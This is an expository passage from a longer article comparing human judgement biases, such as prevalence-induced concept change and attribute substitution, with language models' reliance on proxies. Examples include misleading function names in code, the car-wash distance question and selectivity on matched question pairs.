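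In another experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Online raters had already scored the proposals as ethical, unethical or ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

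The researchers tried several ways of preventing the change. Telling people in advance that blue dots would become less common did not remove it. In another experiment, with 91 participants, they asked some people to judge each shade the same way throughout, and told some of these people that they could win $10 by being among the five most consistent. They used a coefficient to measure how far each group's judgements shifted compared with the stable group's.

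| Condition | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 22.0 |
| Instruction to be consistent | 27.8 |
| Instruction and prize | 15.3 |

The prize reduced the effect by about 30% compared with no instruction, while the instruction alone seems to have increased it. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger payment might work better. In all seven experiments, Harvard students made many quick judgements in a single session. Levari and colleagues suggest that the effect may help explain why people think social problems persist even as they decline, but this extrapolates from laboratory tasks to changes that take decades.

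### Range and rank

An older theory offers one explanation. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge a stimulus by its place among those they have met recently. Two things matter: where the stimulus lies between the lowest and highest recent values, and what share of recent stimuli it exceeds. The judgement J of a stimulus with value S is a weighted average of the two:

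J = w × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (N − 1).

Here N is the number of recent stimuli, and the lowest of them has rank 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the range matters compared with the rank.

Suppose dots run from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), w is 0.5, and a person says "blue" when J is above 0.5. At first the dots are spread evenly over the scale. A dot at 40 is 40% of the way along the range and bluer than 40% of the other dots, so J is 0.40 and the person says "not blue".

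Later, only 6% of dots come from the blue half. A very blue dot still appears occasionally, so the range stays the same. But the dot at 40 is now bluer than about 75% of the others, which raises J to about 0.58, and the person says "blue". The boundary has moved from 50 to about 35, whereas it would have stayed at 50 if only the range mattered.

The theory also predicts that the boundary will move the other way when blue dots become more common. Levari and colleagues found this when they raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. They cite Parducci's work on how context affects judgement but did not fit his formula to their data, so the theory and the data are known to agree only on the direction of the change.

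### The opposite effect in visual search

Earlier studies of people searching for rare objects found the opposite. In one simulation of airport security, people checking X-ray images of luggage missed a far larger share of the guns and knives when weapons appeared in 2% of bags than in 50%. People were less willing to call a doubtful object a weapon when weapons were rare, whereas in Levari's experiments they were more willing to call a doubtful dot blue when blue dots were rare.

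In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference came from whether people were told after each answer if it was correct. The search experiments often gave this feedback, and the dot experiments gave none. To see why this might matter, suppose someone misses 10% of blue dots and mistakes 10% of purple dots for blue.

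| In 100 trials | 50 blue dots | 10 blue dots |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" answers | 50 | 18 |
| Blue dots missed | 5 | 1 |
| Purple dots called blue | 5 | 9 |

Without feedback, this person can notice only that they are answering "blue" less often. They may conclude that they have become too strict and start calling more doubtful dots blue. With feedback, they learn that nine of their ten errors are purple dots they called blue, so they become stricter.

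To test this, Lyu and colleagues had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of each set. They analysed data from 51 participants. Once blue was rare, people called each shade "blue" less often when they got feedback and more often when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so the change was mainly in where they drew the boundary.

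A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes, gave the same result when people received feedback. Without feedback, the concept expanded only for people who had not yet done the task with feedback. The others kept the strict boundary they had just learned. Range-frequency theory does not explain these results on its own, because its formula has no term for feedback and predicts the same shift with or without it.

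Feedback doesn't fully explain the change either. When blue dots were rare, feedback led people to miss some of the clearest ones, which a small shift of the boundary would not do. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback when matches were rare, but became neither stricter nor more lenient without it.

Radiologists cannot receive immediate feedback on every scan, because they read scans whose answers nobody knows yet. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding some scans with known answers to the workload and giving feedback on those, but they note that the effect of such partial feedback is unknown. In earlier work, false feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed led them to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms.

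## Where the comparison with people breaks down

Someone who judges a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks has much in common with a model that judges a complaint's urgency by its length. Both rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, and both make mistakes when it doesn't. They are similar enough that researchers have used a human bias to predict a model's errors.

### Predicting a model's errors from a human bias

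Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs from short descriptions. Based on attribute substitution, a human bias, they suspected that Codex might follow a simple cue instead of working out what the description asked for. They took arithmetic requests that Codex could handle, such as writing a function that adds its inputs, and asked it to give the function a name that described a different calculation, such as "product_plus_2". In the 90 resulting prompts, the target is to follow the description and the proxy is to follow the name.

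| Where the misleading name appeared | Correct | Did what the name says | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading name | 100.0% | not applicable | 0.0% |
| In the description | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| In the function's first line, below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| Above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The first row is 100% by design, because Jones and Steinhardt started from requests that Codex got right. When the name was misleading, most of Codex's programs did what the name described. Attribute substitution does not predict the other errors, which were almost as common when the name came first.

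Jones and Steinhardt used the same idea to predict a more harmful mistake. They asked Codex for programs that would delete only files that used every software package on a list. With one or two packages, Codex was right on 90% of prompts. With three or more, it wrote a program that deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts. Some of these programs deleted any file that used at least one of the packages. Others checked only for the first package, and this became more common as the list grew.

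Models newer than Codex make similar mistakes. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on programs whose variable and function names came from an unrelated program. The models had to choose between a description of the real program and a description of the one that supplied the names. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, close to guessing, and the other three models fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%. Those three stayed at about 99% when neutral placeholders such as "var0" replaced the original names, so they didn't need helpful names, but misleading ones made them choose the wrong description more often.

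Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, asked four smaller open models to predict the output of short programs. When a name or comment contradicted the code, such as by saying "odd" where the code tested for even numbers, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Up to 49% of answers matched the misleading name or comment. The researchers kept only conflicts that affected at least one of the models, so ordinary code would probably cause fewer errors.

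A newer model can also depend on variable names. According to *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 99% of programs right in a standard test of code understanding, but only about 76% after the researchers renamed the variables. Accuracy fell much less for most of the other models.

### Saving effort or following correlations

People tend to substitute an easier question when the original is hard. Codex's errors with deleted files fit this pattern, because they became more common as the condition became more complicated. Its errors with function names do not fit, because following the name did not make the task easier. Codex could already write a function that adds its inputs, and "product_plus_2" describes a longer calculation.

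Jones and Steinhardt suggest another explanation. Codex learned from code on GitHub, where programs may match their names more often than their descriptions. If so, following the name helps the model predict code, which is what it was trained to do, but leads to errors when a user wants a program that fits the description and not the name.

Larger language models seem to learn everyday categories in a similar way. *LECAT* (2026) examined how models learn which features belong to a category, such as the typical properties of an animal. Larger models learned these features better when the category and the feature appeared together in the training text more often than chance would predict. Models of every size struggled when the context weakened or contradicted the association.

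People and models both learn proxies from correlations. People learn from experience, for example, that distant mountains look blurred, and so use blur to judge distance. But whether a person relies on a proxy depends partly on how much effort they make at the time, whereas a model without written reasoning does about the same amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, whichever concept it uses.

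Models that reason before answering can reason more about a hard question. However, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) argues that they do not switch between quick and careful thinking on their own, as people do. Instead, developers and users can set the amount of reasoning.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The target is whether the plan would get the car washed, and the proxy is distance, since walking is usually sensible when a place is close.

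Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used the question to find out how models combine the two. They gave seven open models versions of it with distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model prefers walking. They also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that applied the hidden requirement properly would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores followed nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop scores, lowered by a roughly constant amount:

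s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee shop(d) + δ, with δ below zero.

Suppose a model scores 8 for a coffee shop 50 metres away and −1 for one 2 kilometres away, and δ is −4. Adding δ gives car-wash scores of 4 and −5, so the model recommends walking to the near car wash and driving to the far one. Six of the seven models behaved this way, switching to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

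The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its car-wash curve also fell as distance grew. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking only weakly, with a score of 0.9, so its δ of −2.5 was enough to tip the car-wash recommendation to driving.

These models seem to have answered a mixture of two questions rather than substituting one for the other. The need to bring the car lowered every score, but at short distances the preference for walking was stronger. Some human cases may also be mixtures, like the students who may have given their love lives extra weight when they rated their happiness.

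### Having the concept without applying it

The graduate students who misjudged Tom W.'s field of study knew the statistics they needed, but a trained model may lack the equivalent knowledge. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun barely responded to coins. Retraining the last layer of an image classifier recovers the intended concept only if the earlier layers represent it. Codex differs because it wrote the correct function whenever the misleading name was absent.

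Large language models often fail to apply facts they have learned. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the request in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail, so this figure does not estimate how often such mistakes occur in everyday use.

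When Wu and colleagues removed the task and asked about the relevant fact, models could often state it. A direct question also draws attention to the fact, which may alone explain the improvement. But some answers to the original task already contained the fact. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still carried out the request in 44.0% of all cases, and recognised it and declined in 27.1%.

In attribute substitution, people usually don't notice that they have changed the question. When a model's answer includes the objection but its conclusion doesn't account for it, the error looks more like going along with a user's mistake. The remedy may therefore be different, since the answer already includes the fact and pointing it out again would add nothing.

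A correct answer can also give a misleading impression that a model has applied the target concept. A model may recommend driving to the car wash because it knows the car must be there, or because it always treats driving as the safer option. Li and colleagues distinguished these with 100 pairs of questions, each pair differing by a small edit. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. They then measured selectivity:

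S = p_A − p_R.

p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. A model that always chooses the cautious option has zero selectivity despite a perfect p_A of 1, because its p_R is also 1.

| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
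| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than people, though the human figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same people's ratings to decide which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied and would have come first on ordinary accuracy, but it came fourth on selectivity because it also acted on requirements that were no longer there.

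### What reminders can correct

Reminders help people more with problems like Linda's than with the blue dots, and their effects on language models are equally mixed.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured reasoning prompt on the car-wash question. With this prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials. With the same instructions inside a longer prompt of the kind used in a real product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Instructions that work alone may therefore fail once a developer adds others.

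A reminder may also raise the score without improving the judgement. One of Li and colleagues' prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions that mostly had a hidden requirement, but the model's selectivity on the matched pairs did not improve. The prompt may have only made the model more cautious. Across three prompts and four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a real gain in selectivity.

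Wu and colleagues report more success with short prompts, which substantially reduced failures on their impossible requests. But every one of those requests contained a problem, so a model that objected more often to any request would also have scored better. Shen and colleagues tried both prompts and fine-tuning against misleading names, and neither eliminated the gap between good and misleading names.

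A person who sees the mistake in the Linda problem may remember it the next time, but a model with fixed weights doesn't carry the correction into its next conversation. Developers can let the model keep notes, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments those notes often turned a narrow lesson into an overly broad rule.

### Different ideas of what is similar

A model may group things differently from people, so its proxies may not be among the concepts that seem close to the target, where a person would naturally look first. The maze agents, for example, followed a single colour channel instead of yellow.

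Computer programs make the difference easy to measure, because renaming a variable consistently does not change what a program does. Shen and colleagues tested three models that search for code by placing descriptions and programs in the same numerical space and finding the nearest match. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the correct program, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. The average score, multiplied by 100, fell as follows:

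| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.1 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 47.2 |

For these models, changing the names in a program moves it much further from its description, even though it runs exactly the same way. Renaming is also a common way to make adversarial examples for code models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, without changing what matters for the task.

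Programmers also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading cues in code gave people a false first impression. The effect of such cues depends on how readily the reader, human or model, revises that impression after looking at the rest of the code. In another of their tests, the surrounding code was enough to work out what type of value a variable held, such as a number or a list. Misleading names in that test changed the accuracy of three language models by less than three percentage points in either direction.

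Models and people also judge similarity differently for everyday concepts. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated various colours with 70 concepts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with people's, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models and Italian speakers named different examples first when given a category such as "glass". The models could often tell which of two examples people found more typical, but did worse on categories for which people had named many examples.

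These gaps are small compared with the effect of renaming variables. Language models have learned roughly which colours go with which concepts, and a person's guess about a neighbouring concept is often sensible.

### Which way a boundary moves

When blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested whether a neural network would do the same. They used a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence of inputs and carries some information from one to the next. Each input was a number between 0 and 1. The first 500 training examples were spread evenly over this range. In the next 500, 90% came from the lower half, so the upper category became rare.

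Albrecht and Spektor then tested the network without feedback on data with the same imbalance. It correctly identified nearly all examples of the common category but only 61% of those from the rare one. They concluded that the network had come to favour the common category, the reverse of the human effect. They argue that models trained to minimise errors tend to do this because mistakes about a rare category have little effect on the total error.

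The network had only one hidden unit, though Albrecht and Spektor report that larger versions gave similar results. The network learned from correct labels, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who received feedback also became stricter when blue dots were rare. The network received no feedback during the test, but labels had already shaped its boundary in training, so it might behave like people who receive feedback.

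There is also a simpler explanation of the 61%. Albrecht and Spektor assigned labels at random, with the probability of the upper label given by

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))).

This formula gives an input of 0.45 the upper label 27% of the time, even though the input is in the lower half. In a test set of 999 examples with 10% of inputs from the upper half, about 155 should have the upper label. The reported number is 161, so the test labels seem to have come from this formula. A network with its boundary at 0.5 would then correctly label only about 60% of the examples with the upper label, because the rest have inputs below 0.5.

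The other reported figures support the same conclusion. They imply that the network placed about 99 inputs in the rare category, and about 100 should have come from the upper half. Noisy labels could therefore explain almost all of the low recall, with little or no movement of the boundary.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the blue-dot task with a large language model. The closest evidence comes from *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which four models rated how relevant passages were to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The same moderately relevant passages came after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. Three of the models, including GPT-4, generally rated the moderately relevant passages higher after irrelevant ones, as people do. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches and tended slightly the other way in the longest.

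This resembles the human effect with blue dots, because in both a doubtful case looks more like a member of the category when clear members are scarce. It also fits range-frequency theory, because a moderately relevant passage ranks higher among irrelevant ones. However, Chen and colleagues compared separate batches and did not make relevant passages gradually rarer, and the models they tested are several generations old.

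In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 newer models make yes-or-no judgements after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Their judgements shifted by about five percentage points on average, and by more on items where the model was already uncertain. The paper's formula and its description of the results give opposite directions for the shift, so the paper doesn't show whether models expand a concept that has become rare.

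### Learning from human text

Small networks that start from random weights are a poor guide to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing contains people's concepts and their explanations of common mistakes. A model that reasons before answering can also consider what the question asks, as people do when they stop to think. Some differences between people and models may therefore shrink as models improve.

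There is some evidence for this. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 programs and asked it to work out what each was meant to do. The model failed only three times in nearly 600 attempts, and hiding the function names made little difference. All three failures involved programs with hidden names and deliberately added bugs. This is an easier test than Jones and Steinhardt's, because a hidden name can't mislead the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity on the matched pairs is stronger evidence, since those questions did contain a misleading cue and the model did about as well as the human raters.

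Models can also learn human errors from human text. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from their training data people's tendency to rate a passage by comparing it with earlier ones. A model could become more like people in this respect without becoming more accurate.

Progress is also uneven between models of similar ability. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on the original programs, but Gemini 3 Pro did much better when the code's surface form changed.
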